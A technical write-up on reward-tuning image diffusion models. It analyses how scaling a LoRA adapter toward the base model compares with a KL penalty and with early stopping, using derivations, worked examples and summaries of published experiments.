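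The choice of H simplifies the algebra, but H does not measure how much the images change. If part of the update removes variety from the backgrounds and the reward model's score does not depend on backgrounds, the lemma's penalty for that part is zero. H also has zero curvature in that direction, so the penalised problem has many solutions, and the scaled model is only one of them.

Thorkelsdottir and Banerjee have a result of the same form for predictions. They minimise the path KL to a target model plus β times the path KL to the pretrained model, and the solution is a weighted average of the two models' velocities, with a share of 1/(1 + β) for the target. Here the two terms do have the same curvature, because both measure squared velocity differences against the same noise. But their proof minimises the objective separately for each noisy picture, and changing the velocity also changes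 which noisy pictures the sampler reaches. The average is exact only if the difference between the two models' velocities is equally large for every noisy picture at a given noise level. In the range where the network is linear in its weights, averaging predictions and averaging weights give the same model.

### Replacing the lemma's penalty with KL

None of these papers works out what happens to Lemma 2 when its penalty is the one trainers use. The derivation below does, and it needs only the two approximations above, but it is not backed by experiments.

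Write d for the change from the base weights. The aim is to minimise the lost reward plus λ times the KL:

½ (d − Δ)ᵀH(d − Δ) + λ · ½ dᵀFd

Setting the derivative to zero gives H(d − Δ) + λFd = 0, so

d = (H + λF)⁻¹HΔ

The solution d lies on the interpolation path only if d = sΔ for some s. Substituting sΔ for d and rearranging gives λs · FΔ = (1 − s) · HΔ. So scaling solves the KL-penalised problem only if FΔ and HΔ point in the same direction. Roughly, every part of the update has to gain the same reward per unit of KL. There is no reason to expect this in general, because H comes from the reward model and F from the generator.

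For example, suppose a model has two weights. The reward is equally curved in both, H = diag(1, 1), but the second weight changes the image distribution nine times as much as the first, measured by KL, so F = diag(1, 9). If the update is Δ = (1, 1), the tuned model's reward gain is ½(1 + 1) = 1 and its KL is ½(1 + 9) = 5.

With λ = 1, the formula gives d = (1/2, 1/10). The penalty keeps half of the change in the direction where KL grows slowly and a tenth in the direction where it grows nine times as fast. The reward lost is ½(0.5² + 0.9²) = 0.53, and the KL is ½(0.5² + 9 × 0.1²) = 0.17.

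Scaling has to shrink both by the same factor, s. The scaled model's KL is 5s², which equals 0.17 at s ≈ 0.18. The lost reward is then (1 − s)² ≈ 0.67, so the scaled model keeps 33% of the gain, while the penalised model keeps 47% at the same KL. To match the penalised model's reward, the scaled model would need s ≈ 0.27, which raises its KL to 0.37, more than twice the penalised model's.

The gap depends on how strong the penalty is:

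| λ | Penalised change d | KL | Reward lost with penalty | s with equal KL | Reward lost with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.91, 0.53) | 1.66 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.10) | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 10 | (0.09, 0.01) | 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

If F were diag(5, 5), the tuned model would still have a KL of 5, and each scaled model on the path would also have the same KL as before. But the penalised solution would then lie on the path, so the two methods would perform equally well. You therefore cannot tell from the KL along the interpolation path whether a better model lies off it.

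In this quadratic model, scaling can match an ideal KL penalty but never beat it, because the penalised solution has the highest reward of all weight changes with the same KL or less. Clark and colleagues' result in favour of scaling doesn't contradict this, since they compared the methods on a held-out reward, and a real penalised run may stop far from its optimum. The quadratic model also covers only weights near the base, while the optimum over unrestricted distributions is the reweighted base distribution. The example shows that the two methods can differ and in which direction, but it doesn't give the size of the difference in a real image generator, where nobody knows how well H and F align.

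### What image models show

Nobody seems to have published a plot of KL or prediction distance against s for a reward-tuned image generator. Jena and colleagues plot reward against KL only for models trained with eight different values of λ, from 0.1 to 50. The scaled models appear only in their plots of reward against diversity.

The nearest measurement is in *LoRAtorio* (2025), a paper on combining several adapters in one image. It compares the base model's noise predictions with those of the same model with one adapter, using 100 random seeds and no prompt, and reduces the predictions to two dimensions before computing the KL divergence. Adapters for specific characters and artistic styles had a higher KL from the base model than adapters for backgrounds and generic objects. All the adapters ran at full strength, so the experiment doesn't test the square law. A KL in two dimensions can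 also miss most of the difference between predictions with thousands of entries.

Some studies have varied the adapter's strength, but without measuring KL. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports results for a LoRA that pulled portraits toward a face resembling Marilyn Monroe, using weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and three seeds. The faces jumped from one identity to another between 0.5 and 0.75 instead of changing gradually. That test used only fifteen images, and Clark and colleagues saw smooth changes when they scaled their reward-tuned adapters, which are closer to the case here.

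The KL can change smoothly even when the image from a single seed jumps like this. A deterministic sampler can produce different faces from two nearly identical velocity fields if the starting noise is near the border between the regions that lead to each face. As s grows, the border moves and seeds cross it one at a time. The KL depends on the share of seeds on each side, which changes gradually. So a sweep with one seed is a poor way to judge how far the distribution has moved.

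Li and colleagues also varied a single global scale, again with video adapters on the compressed model. The average share of the adapters' effect that survived was 0 without the adapter, 0.12 at a scale of 0.75 and −0.46 at full strength. Video quality was 0.924, 0.901 and 0.903 at the same settings. Neither measure is a KL, and the adapters came from a different model. Still, the surviving effect changed sign between 0.75 and 1, so an adapter's effect may not be proportional to its scale.

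Anyone with a tuned model can measure the missing curve by running a noise-adding sampler with the scaled model and, at each step, also running the base model on the same noisy picture. The estimate is the squared difference between the two centres divided by 2σ_t², summed over the steps and averaged over prompts and seeds. This takes one extra network call per step, or two with classifier-free guidance, and doesn't require building F, which would have a trillion entries for a million weights.

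The comparison should use the guided predictions, since those are what the sampler uses. At a guidance weight of 7.5, which Jena and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion 1.4, guidance multiplies the squared difference by 7.5², or about 56, if the update changes only the prompted prediction, but leaves it unchanged if the update changes the prompted and unprompted predictions equally.

Repeating the measurement at s = 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 and dividing each result by s² tests whether the square law holds for that model. If the four quotients are about equal, it holds, and the KL column of the table above applies to the model. If they drift as s approaches 1, the linear approximation has failed somewhere along the path, and the measured values should replace the predicted ones.

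## Choosing the scale: how reward and quality move between the two models

The quadratic formulas for reward and KL give a first guess at s, but a real adapter's curves can differ from them, so the final choice needs a sweep. The user generates the same set of pictures at several values of s, scores each batch, and keeps the value that does best on measures that training did not optimise.

### Running the sweep

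The prompts should be new to the tuned model and cover the kinds of pictures it will have to make. The models Jena and colleagues tuned drifted toward a cartoon look, so their pictures matched the text less well when a prompt asked for a photo. An average over photos and paintings could hide this drop.

Each prompt needs several seeds, and these should be the same for every value of s, so that images at different scales start from the same noise and differ less by chance. Guidance weight, sampler and number of steps should stay at the values planned for real use. If guidance weight changes along with s, you can't tell from the sweep which one altered the images, and the best s at a guidance weight of 7.5 may not be the best at 5. Clark and colleagues suggest that users could eventually adjust the scale much as they now adjust guidance strength.

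Five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) are enough to show the shape of the curves, and steps of 0.1 require about twice as many pictures. With 100 prompts and eight seeds, the five-value sweep takes 800 pictures per value, or 4,000 in total. Jena and colleagues generated about 6,800 pictures per setting. To measure reward, they used over 1,600 prompts from the public PartiPrompts collection and 800 from each of four HPSv2 categories. To measure diversity, they picked 40 complex prompts by hand and generated 50 pictures for each.

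At each value of s, the user records:

- the trained reward;
- at least one held-out reward;
- text alignment, usually the CLIP score, which is the similarity between CLIP's descriptions of the picture and of the prompt;
- diversity, both between seeds and relative to the base model;
- a contact sheet with one row per seed and one column per value of s.

The trained reward alone isn't enough to choose the scale, since it will usually be highest at s = 1. In *GARDO*'s experiments, a model trained without a KL penalty scored well on its trained reward but poorly on diversity, an aesthetic score and HPSv3, the successor to HPSv2. Its images were noisy, with blurred backgrounds and ripples along edges.

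A held-out reward normally rises much less than the trained one. When Clark and colleagues trained on PickScore, the HPSv2 score rose from 0.270 to 0.288, about a quarter of the gain from training on HPSv2 directly. Some of that rise may come from errors the two reward models share, because both were built from the same version of CLIP. A held-out measure of a different kind, such as an artefact detector or an object-counting test, is a stronger check.

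The CLIP score is more useful for detecting a problem than for choosing the best s. Jena and colleagues found that their fully tuned models consistently had lower CLIP scores than the base model, but that the score hardly varied with the strength of the remedy.

Diversity needs two measures. The first is the average DreamSim distance over all pairs of seeds for one prompt (28 pairs for eight seeds). DreamSim is a network trained to judge how alike two images look to people, so the average falls when different seeds produce more similar images. The second measure, recall, compares the scaled model with the base model. Jena and colleagues compute it from the features that an image-recognition network extracts. They draw a ball around each of the scaled model's images, reaching to its tenth-nearest neighbour, and recall is the share of the base model's images that fall inside at least one ball.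 A collapsed model has small balls packed closely together, so most of the base model's images fall outside them.

Recall also falls if every picture shifts in style while the variety stays the same. To separate a style shift from a loss of variety, Jena and colleagues propose a spectral distance, which compares only how widely the features spread. They also use FID, a common measure that compares both the average and the spread, and it can favour a model that has lost variety. Suppose the base model's pictures are single numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A half-collapsed model with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 has an FID of 0.25, while a model with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 has an FID of 1, so FID ranks the half-collapsed model higher. The spectral distance is 0.56 for the half-collapsed model and 0 for the shifted one. The choice of measure also mattered in Jena and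 colleagues' sweeps of real models, where LoRA scaling was competitive on FID but had low recall and a larger spectral distance, especially with SDXL.

The starting choice is the s where the held-out reward peaks, if diversity and the contact sheet look acceptable there. If the held-out reward is still rising at s = 1, either the adapter has not overshot or the held-out reward has the same flaws as the training reward, and telling which requires looking at the images. If the held-out reward is highest at s = 0, training has not improved anything that reward measures.

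### A sweep with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the gain in trained reward is 2s − s², which reaches 1 at s = 1, and the held-out gain is s − 0.8s². The last column is the KL share that the quadratic approximation predicts.

| s | Trained gain | Held-out gain | Share of full KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 25% |
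| 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 56% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 100% |

The held-out gain peaks at s = 0.625, where its slope, 1 − 1.6s, is zero. At this scale, the model keeps 86% of the trained gain and has a held-out gain of 0.31, compared with 0.20 for the fully tuned model. A quarter of the update gives the same held-out gain as the full update.

In a real sweep, the user has the table but not the formulas. Since scales 0.5 and 0.75 tie, the peak probably lies between them. A second pass at 0.55, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7 would give 0.308, 0.312, 0.312 and 0.308.

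Differences that small are hard to measure. Suppose the difference in held-out score between two scales, for the same prompt and seed, has a standard deviation of 0.5 across pictures. With 400 pictures per setting, the average difference has a standard error of 0.025, twice the gap between s = 0.5 and the peak. Making that gap two standard errors wide would take 6,400 pictures per setting, so a third pass is rarely worth the computing time.

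If several values of s give about the same held-out reward, the smallest is usually best. Here s = 0.5 has less than half the KL of s = 0.75, so it should keep more of the base model's variety without lowering held-out reward.

Choosing s by a held-out reward means that reward is no longer fully held out. The bias is small because s is the only number being tuned, but the final score should still come from prompts that the sweep did not use.

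### How smooth real paths are

A five-value sweep assumes that nothing drastic happens between the values. For image generators, the published evidence on this is mostly pictures. Clark and colleagues show images at increasing scales for an HPSv2 adapter and a PickScore adapter, and describe both progressions as smooth. The paper's grids mixing the two adapters use coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Where one coefficient is 0, the grids show the other adapter scaled alone, but they have no images between 0 and 0.5, so they can't show whether changes in that range were gradual.

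*SHORTFT* (2025), which trains on rewards through a version of the generator that needs only a few sampling steps, repeats the strips for both rewards with four prompts, including a motorcycle in the dirt and Greek ruins under a starry sky, and describes the interpolation as seamless. To reduce overfitting to the reward, it scales the adapters by 0.75 for its other sample pictures, the same value Clark and colleagues chose. The repetition makes it less likely that the smoothness depends on one training method, but neither set of strips measures smoothness, and authors choose which prompts to print. The shared use of 0.75 does not show that it is the best scale for either reward.

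The numerical evidence comes from image classifiers, where the method began. Wortsman and colleagues introduced WiSE-FT in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021). They started from a zero-shot model, which can classify pictures without training on the task, and fine-tuned it on labelled pictures. The fine-tuned model was highly accurate on pictures like those in the training set, but the zero-shot model was more robust on unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

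In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), a CLIP model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photos, reached 75.9% accuracy there but averaged 44.2% on five other test sets.

WiSE-FT averages the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. Averaging improved accuracy on unfamiliar pictures and kept it high on familiar ones. Accuracy also stayed high along the straight line between the two models' weights, which Wortsman and colleagues connect to earlier findings about models that share part of their training history.

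In WiSE-FT, a classifier's accuracy on familiar pictures corresponds to the trained reward, and its accuracy on unfamiliar ones to the held-out reward. But accuracy does not measure variety. A classifier also runs once per picture, while a generator runs at every sampling step, so a small fault caused by interpolation could grow. The WiSE-FT results are a good reason to try scaling a reward-tuned generator, but weak evidence about how its pictures will change.

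Straight-line interpolation can also fail. *Masked Images* trains classifiers partly on pictures with regions covered up, and suggests that the resulting weights may leave the "basin", the low-loss region that contains the pretrained model and most ordinarily fine-tuned ones. Outside it, the line between two good models can pass through bad ones. Long or aggressive reward tuning might do the same to a generator. If it did, a sweep would show a dip, with picture quality worse at s = 0.5 than at both ends. An earlier checkpoint would then be safer than any scale near the dip.

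### When a single picture jumps

Smooth averages can hide jumps like the one in the portrait adapter. A toy distribution shows how often to expect them.

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, test reward-tuning methods on points in a plane. The base distribution has three equal clusters centred on the corners of a triangle with sides of length 6, each with a spread of about 1 unit. The reward rises by 0.5 for each unit to the right. Under a KL penalty with λ = 1, the ideal tuned distribution is the base distribution reweighted by exp(reward).

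Applying only a fraction s of the reward gives a family of distributions between the base and the ideal. Scaling a network's weights need not follow this family exactly, but the calculation shows how a gradual change in reward divides among the seeds:

| s | Left cluster | Middle cluster | Right cluster | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 28% | 59% | 3.81 |
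| 1 | 4% | 18% | 79% | 4.37 |

Each cluster moves only half a unit to the right between s = 0 and s = 1. Most of the rise in reward comes from points that change cluster, each moving about 6 units. With a sampler that adds no noise, at least 45% of the seeds therefore have to switch cluster somewhere along the path, or about 4.5% per step in a sweep with steps of 0.1. A contact sheet with eight seeds would show a jump roughly once every three columns, although the average reward rises smoothly.

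In image generators, a cluster might be a layout, such as an animal seen from the side or from the front. Jena and colleagues explain why the choice between such options happens early in sampling, using the example of a single number that is close to either +1 or −1. When the clean number has a weight of only 0.1 in the mix, the two options are centred at +0.1 and −0.1 under noise with a standard deviation of about 1, so the noisy value is compatible with both and sampling can end at either. When little noise is left, the value is already near one option, and the remaining steps only refine it.

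A small change in the network's early predictions can therefore give a seed a different layout, which the later denoising steps can't reverse. This is probably also why, on a contact sheet, colours and textures can shift a little with every increase or decrease in s, while layout changes abruptly.

To count the jumps, the user can compute the DreamSim distance between neighbouring columns for each seed. A seed that jumps has one distance much larger than the rest. If seeds jump at different values of s, the averages can still be smooth, and the sweep remains a sound way to choose s. If most seeds jump at the same value, the distribution changes abruptly there, and the sweep needs a finer grid around that value.

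Jumps in composition matter more to someone adjusting one particular picture. Moving s from 0.6 to 0.65 may replace the composition entirely, and values in between may not give an intermediate one. The contact sheet shows which range of s keeps the layout.

### One scale for all layers, or several

Language models show a similar trade-off after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score highly on a reward model of human preferences. RLHF can make a model worse at skills it had learned before, a loss known as the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compares many remedies and finds model averaging, which mixes the weights from before and after RLHF, particularly effective. The paper's theoretical analysis attributes the benefit to the greater variety of features in the averaged model.

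The paper then introduces Heterogeneous Model Averaging, which divides the model into parts and gives each its own averaging ratio, instead of moving every layer back by the same amount. It chooses the ratios that maximise the alignment reward while keeping the total alignment tax the same. This gave a better trade-off than a single ratio in tests with several RLHF algorithms and two language models, OpenLLaMA-3B and Mistral-7B. An open preference model and GPT-4 judged the results.

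Using a separate scale for each layer could help. In the two-weight example from the quadratic model, no single s could match the KL penalty, but if the two weights belonged to different layers, scales of 0.5 and 0.1 would reproduce the penalised solution for λ = 1 exactly. A real layer contains many directions that would each need their own scale, so one scale per layer could close only part of the gap to the penalised solution.

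With LoRA, this only requires multiplying each layer's existing factor by its own s, but the search gets much larger. Three groups of layers with five values each make 125 combinations instead of five, which is why Heterogeneous Model Averaging optimises the ratios instead of trying them all. Tuning more numbers also makes overfitting more likely, especially when the method maximises the reward that already caused the overshoot. For an image generator, a reasonable order is to find the best single s first, then vary one group of layers around it and keep the change only if it also improves results on new prompts.

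### Scales above 1

Software usually accepts values of s above 1, which continue the straight line past the tuned model. Some adapters are meant to be used this way, such as the few-step adapter in vLLM's guide, which has a scale of 1.3. There is less reason to do this after reward tuning. Under the quadratic approximation, the KL is 2.25 times its s = 1 value at s = 1.5 and four times at s = 2, while the trained reward falls if training had already reached the reward's peak. Clark et al. and Jena et al. define scaling only with multipliers below 1.

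Ekin and colleagues tested larger scales with their adapter for language models. It corrects activations instead of weights, so the result is only an analogy for LoRA. They varied the strength of the corrections from 0 to 3 and measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. With corrections at six layers, perplexity fell from 5.34 without the adapter to 1.71 at the trained strength, then rose to 2.49 at 1.5, 7.31 at 2 and 219 at 3. With a correction at only one layer, it was 1.96 at the trained strength and 5.51 at 3.

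The logarithm of perplexity is the usual training loss of a language model. Taking logarithms therefore gives the share of the improvement in loss that remains at each scale, and this can be compared with 2s − s²:

| Scale | 2s − s² | Six layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 67% | 92% |
| 2 | 0% | −28% | 67% |
| 3 | −300% | −326% | −3% |

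The formula is fairly close for the six-layer adapter even at a scale of 3, while the one-layer adapter degrades much more slowly. At half strength, both keep more than the predicted 75% of the gain, which supports the idea that the last part of an update adds little.

Ekin and colleagues cannot fully explain why the two adapters differ, but they suspect that the overshoot accumulates across layers. An image generator's LoRA adapter usually changes many layers, and the sampler runs all of them at every step, so the six-layer column is probably the better guide.

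One value above 1 is still useful in a sweep because it tests whether training converged, as the formula 2s − s² assumes. If the trained reward is higher at s = 1.25 than at s = 1, training stopped before reaching the peak. The test requires only the trained reward. In the invented sweep, the held-out gain falls back to zero at s = 1.25.

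## Scaling compared with a KL penalty and early stopping

Sweeping the scale finds the best value for one adapter, but it doesn't test whether a KL penalty or an earlier checkpoint would have given a better model. Two studies have compared scaling directly with other remedies. Clark and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Jena and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL. Newer generators have since replaced both models, so the results are only a rough guide to current ones.

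### Training on one reward and testing on another

Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and used PickScore as the held-out reward. All their runs used DRaFT-LV with the settings for large experiments, 10,000 steps and rank-32 adapters. They scaled the final adapter by constants below 1, and for early stopping they evaluated checkpoints from across the run. For the KL penalty, they trained several models, each with a different weight β on the squared difference between the fine-tuned and base models' noise predictions.

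Scaling generalised to PickScore better than a KL penalty or early stopping did. The paper shows this in a plot and gives no figures in the text, so the size of the advantage is less clear than the ranking. Scaling and early stopping also took much less compute than the KL penalty, which needed another run of about 128 TPU-hours for every value of β.

All of the models had some regularisation because the optimiser applied weight decay, which shrinks the LoRA matrices a little at every step and so pulls the model toward the base. Clark and colleagues found that this helped slightly but was not critical.

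Clark and colleagues tested a limited KL penalty, computed only from the predictions at the last of the fifty denoising steps. The adapter affects far more of the sampling run. When they applied it only to the final steps, the images hardly changed until it covered at least 10 to 20 of them, and applying it early in sampling also mattered. The early steps largely settle the layout, so a penalty on the last step barely restrains the changes that make all seeds produce the same composition.

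In the quadratic model, an ideal KL penalty never does worse than scaling, but a penalty on only the last step can. Take the two-weight example, where the second weight adds nine times as much KL as the first. Suppose the second weight mainly affects layout, so that the last step contributes only 0.1 to the KL curvature of the first weight and 0.01 to that of the second. With a penalty strength of 10, the penalised run ends at (0.50, 0.91) and keeps 87% of the reward gain, with a KL of 3.84 over the whole sampling run. The unpenalised model scaled to s = 0.64 keeps the same share of the gain with a KL of 2.05.

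Jena and colleagues sum their penalty over all sampling steps but compute gradients through only the last K. They say that all their experiments trained through only the last step. If their KL runs did too, their penalty had the same limitation. Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO includes the penalty at every step. In their PickScore run, it preserved variety and reduced the reward gain by about 6%, which suggests that a KL penalty can do better than both comparisons show.

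### How much a held-out reward can show

Clark and colleagues also measured how much training on one reward improves scores on another. The table gives HPSv2 scores, averaged over four categories of test prompts, for models trained in different ways. Each percentage is a model's gain as a share of the gain from training on HPSv2 itself with the benchmark's training prompts.

| Training | DRaFT-1 | Share of gain | DRaFT-LV | Share of gain |
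|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.2695 | 0% | 0.2695 | 0% |
| HPSv2, benchmark prompts | 0.3467 | 100% | 0.3536 | 100% |
| HPSv2, Pick-a-Pic prompts | 0.3332 | 83% | 0.3349 | 78% |
| PickScore | 0.2875 | 23% | 0.2870 | 21% |

The gain shrinks by about a fifth when the prompts change and by nearly four fifths when the reward changes. DRaFT-LV scored higher on HPSv2 than DRaFT-1 when trained on HPSv2, but not when trained on PickScore. The PickScore-trained model still beat every untuned model in the paper's table, including SDXL Base 0.9 at 0.2773, so the gain does transfer between rewards, though weakly.

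The comparison of scaling, early stopping and the KL penalty tests transfer in the opposite direction, from HPSv2 to PickScore, which the table does not cover. If transfer is about as weak in that direction, the held-out gains being compared were small, and modest differences in set-up could change the ranking of the three methods.

PickScore is also a weak check here because it shares its underlying network with HPSv2 and does not measure variety. Clark and colleagues collected no human ratings for this comparison.

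Their sample pictures don't settle the matter either. The model they scaled to 0.75 looks better than the unscaled single-reward models, but it had also trained on a mix of three rewards, so the improvement could come from the scaling, the mix or both.

### How a scaled model differs from an early checkpoint

An early checkpoint and a scaled model can differ even when they have the same trained reward. Plain gradient ascent moves fastest along the directions where the reward is steepest, so an early checkpoint has learned most of the changes in those directions and little of the others, whereas scaling keeps the same fraction of every change.

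Suppose the reward has curvature 9 in one weight and 1 in another, and the full update is again (1, 1). When training has covered 90% of the distance in the steep weight, it has covered only 23% in the shallow one. Stopping there keeps 93% of the full update's reward gain. Scaling the full update by s = 0.74 gives the same gain and moves both weights 74% of the way.

The scaled model is better if the steep weight produces garish colours that the reward model scores highly, because the early checkpoint keeps most of that damage and little of the real improvement. If the steep weight produces the real improvement, the checkpoint is better. Clark and colleagues' result would fit a reward that rises most steeply in the directions a generator exploits, but they didn't test this. Their optimiser, AdamW, also evens out step sizes between weights, so real checkpoints probably differ less from scaled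 models than they do in the example.

Early stopping, unlike scaling, also depends on where the checkpoints fall. In their 10,000-step runs, Clark and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by 10/√step after the first 100 steps, so about half of the summed learning rate is used by step 2,750. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the first comes after 28% of the total, and later ones are increasingly close together. Under this schedule, saving at steps 100, 400, 900, 1,600 and so on would space the checkpoints evenly by summed learning rate.

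### Reward plotted against diversity

Jena and colleagues instead examined how much variety each remedy preserves at a given trained reward. They trained both base models on PickScore and on HPSv2, for four configurations, using 50,000 prompts from the Pick-a-Pic dataset. Each run took four hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours. They tried eight KL weights λ (0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50), so the penalty took 256 GPU-hours per configuration.

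Each configuration's scaling curve needed only one tuned model, although each scale still requires its own pictures for evaluation. Jena and colleagues do not list the scales, but the total number of pictures they report implies five to seven scales per configuration. They generated pictures for all the PartiPrompts in under half an hour with a method that runs two networks at every step. At that rate, the 6,800 pictures for one setting take at most about two GPU-hours.

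The best KL weight differed widely between the two base models. SDXL produced good pictures at λ = 10, and smaller values brought no visible improvement. Stable Diffusion 1.4 did best at λ = 0.1 and broke down during training at the larger values. A strong penalty should in theory keep a model close to its base, so the breakdown suggests unstable training rather than a fault in the KL objective. The breakdown also makes the KL curve for that model look worse than it might with a carefully tuned penalty. The scaling curve, by contrast, always includes the base model at one end.

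Jena and colleagues then plotted the trained reward against FID, recall and spectral distance, all measured relative to the base model. Scaling tended to beat the KL penalty for the models trained on PickScore, but the KL penalty seemed to do better for those trained on HPSv2. Clark and colleagues also report their comparisons as plots.

Even in the PickScore plots, scaling had the low recall and larger spectral distance noted earlier, especially with SDXL. Spectral distance ignores shifts in style, so the scaled SDXL model's images were probably still less varied than the base model's.

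For Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained on HPSv2, scaling did best in Clark and colleagues' test, but the KL penalty seemed to do best in Jena and colleagues'. Both results can be right, because the two studies measured different things. Clark and colleagues used a held-out reward, which doesn't detect repetition, so a model that made the same attractive picture every time could score well. Jena and colleagues measured diversity together with the trained reward. These measures don't detect exploitation of the reward, so a model that made varied but oversaturated pictures could do well. Jena and colleagues also trained differently, with a constant learning rate and 25 sampling steps instead of 50.

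Neither study includes human comparisons of scaling with the alternatives. Jena and colleagues collected more than 1,500 votes from 36 participants, but these compared only the unregularised model with annealed importance guidance, which relies on the base model early in sampling and on the tuned model later. That method beat both scaling and the KL penalty in the reward-diversity plots.

### Newer controls that act during training

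Later work has mostly tried to improve the restraint applied during training. *GARDO* (2025) starts from the complaint that an ordinary KL penalty restrains every picture, including those whose high reward is deserved. Its method, also called GARDO, changes reinforcement learning in three ways:

- It applies the KL penalty only to the pictures whose reward looks least trustworthy, about 10% of them. To find these, it compares how highly the trained reward ranks a picture within the batch with how highly two other reward models rank it.
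- It replaces the fixed base model in the penalty with a recent copy of the model in training. The copy is renewed whenever the KL passes a threshold, or after 100 gradient steps at the latest.
- If a picture scores better than its group's average, training multiplies that advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. DINOv3, a general-purpose image-recognition network, supplies the features for measuring the distance.

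The main experiments tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In the table below, GenEval accuracy is the trained reward, and HPSv3 and PickScore are held out. Each tuned model trained for 2,000 steps.

| Model | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
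| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

GARDO reached the accuracy of the unpenalised run and recovered most of the lost HPSv3 score, though it stayed slightly below the base model on both held-out rewards. The run with an ordinary penalty did better on those rewards but learned less of the task in the same number of steps. On a second task, drawing legible text, the score used for training rose from 0.58 to 0.92 after 600 steps with GARDO, 0.93 without a penalty and 0.86 with an ordinary one. The HPSv3 score was 9.75 with GARDO, which matched the base model, 8.11 without a penalty and 9.89 with an ordinary one.

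The diversity score favours GARDO because it measures distance between DINOv3 features, which GARDO also rewards during training. Some of the rise above the base model's 21.84 may therefore come from training on the measure itself. Two of the paper's other "unseen" scores, the LAION aesthetic score and ImageReward, come from the same models GARDO uses to choose which pictures to penalise, so HPSv3 and PickScore are cleaner evidence.

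The gains in diversity also depend on the training algorithm. With DiffusionNFT, a different reinforcement learning method, diversity fell to 11.78 without a penalty, 13.87 with an ordinary penalty and 14.57 with GARDO, all far below the base model. Training with the ordinary penalty reached a GenEval score of 0.72 after 400 steps and 0.90 after 1,200, while GARDO reached 0.95 after 400.

*GARDO* also reports results for FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter model, with HPSv2 as the trained reward. GARDO outperformed both the base model and a KL-penalised run on rewards it was not trained on. None of the experiments on either model includes a scaled adapter, even though the tuned models are LoRA adapters and the comparison would need only sampling, not more training.

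The quadratic formulas allow a rough comparison between a scaled adapter and the other methods. At s = 0.5, the unpenalised GenEval model would keep three quarters of its accuracy gain, for an accuracy of 0.87. If the losses in HPSv3 and diversity grow in proportion to KL, they would be a quarter as large, giving scores of about 8.96 and 20.3. The scaled model would then score higher than the ordinary KL penalty on accuracy but lower on HPSv3, and lower than GARDO on all three measures. These are guesses from a formula, and a sweep could easily contradict them. A sweep would need to take alpha and the rank from the adapter's configuration, because the paper gives them as 64 and 32 in one place and as 32 and 64 in another.

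Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, change the reward instead of the penalty. They compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to a picture makes a classifier give a wrong answer. If a small change to a picture can raise its reward sharply, they argue, a generator can learn to make that change without improving the picture. Their remedy is to train on the lowest reward in a small neighbourhood of each picture:

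r_flat(x) = the minimum of r(x + δ) over all changes δ smaller than ρ

Searching the whole neighbourhood would be too slow, so the method takes one small step from the picture in the direction that lowers the reward fastest and evaluates the reward there. It also nudges the generator's weights in the direction that lowers the reward, computes the training gradient at that point, and applies the gradient to the original weights. Since the nudged weights produce a new picture, each training step probably needs about twice the computation.

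To test this idea, Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT-K and tracked how sharply the reward changed around the generated images. Sharper rewards correlated with lower PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67) scores. These measurements come from successive points in training, when many things change together, so they don't prove that sharpness causes the decline. In one DRaFT-LV example, ordinary training raised the HPSv2.1 score but lowered other rewards and image quality, while training on the flattened reward improved all of them.

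The method works with several kinds of reward backpropagation, and the paper's opening image comparison covers Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. Each panel shows the base model, an ordinary tuned model and one tuned on the flattened reward, but no scaled adapter. The method could also work together with scaling. If training finds a region where the reward is flat in the weights, moving the weights slightly back toward the base model should reduce the reward only slightly.

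*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, 2026) uses another training-time control, reusing stored samples from earlier in training to help preserve variety.

### Which remedy to use

Scaling is the only one of the three methods available to someone who has downloaded a finished adapter and has no training set-up. It is also the sensible first step after a run, because a sweep takes a few GPU-hours, whereas a new KL run took Jena and colleagues 32. If the run saved checkpoints, the sweep can cover several of them. Besides the base model, four checkpoints at scales 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give 16 settings, including combinations that neither scaling nor early stopping can produce alone.

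Early stopping makes most sense when the final model has collapsed so badly that image quality dips at intermediate scales. The user can still scale the earlier checkpoint.

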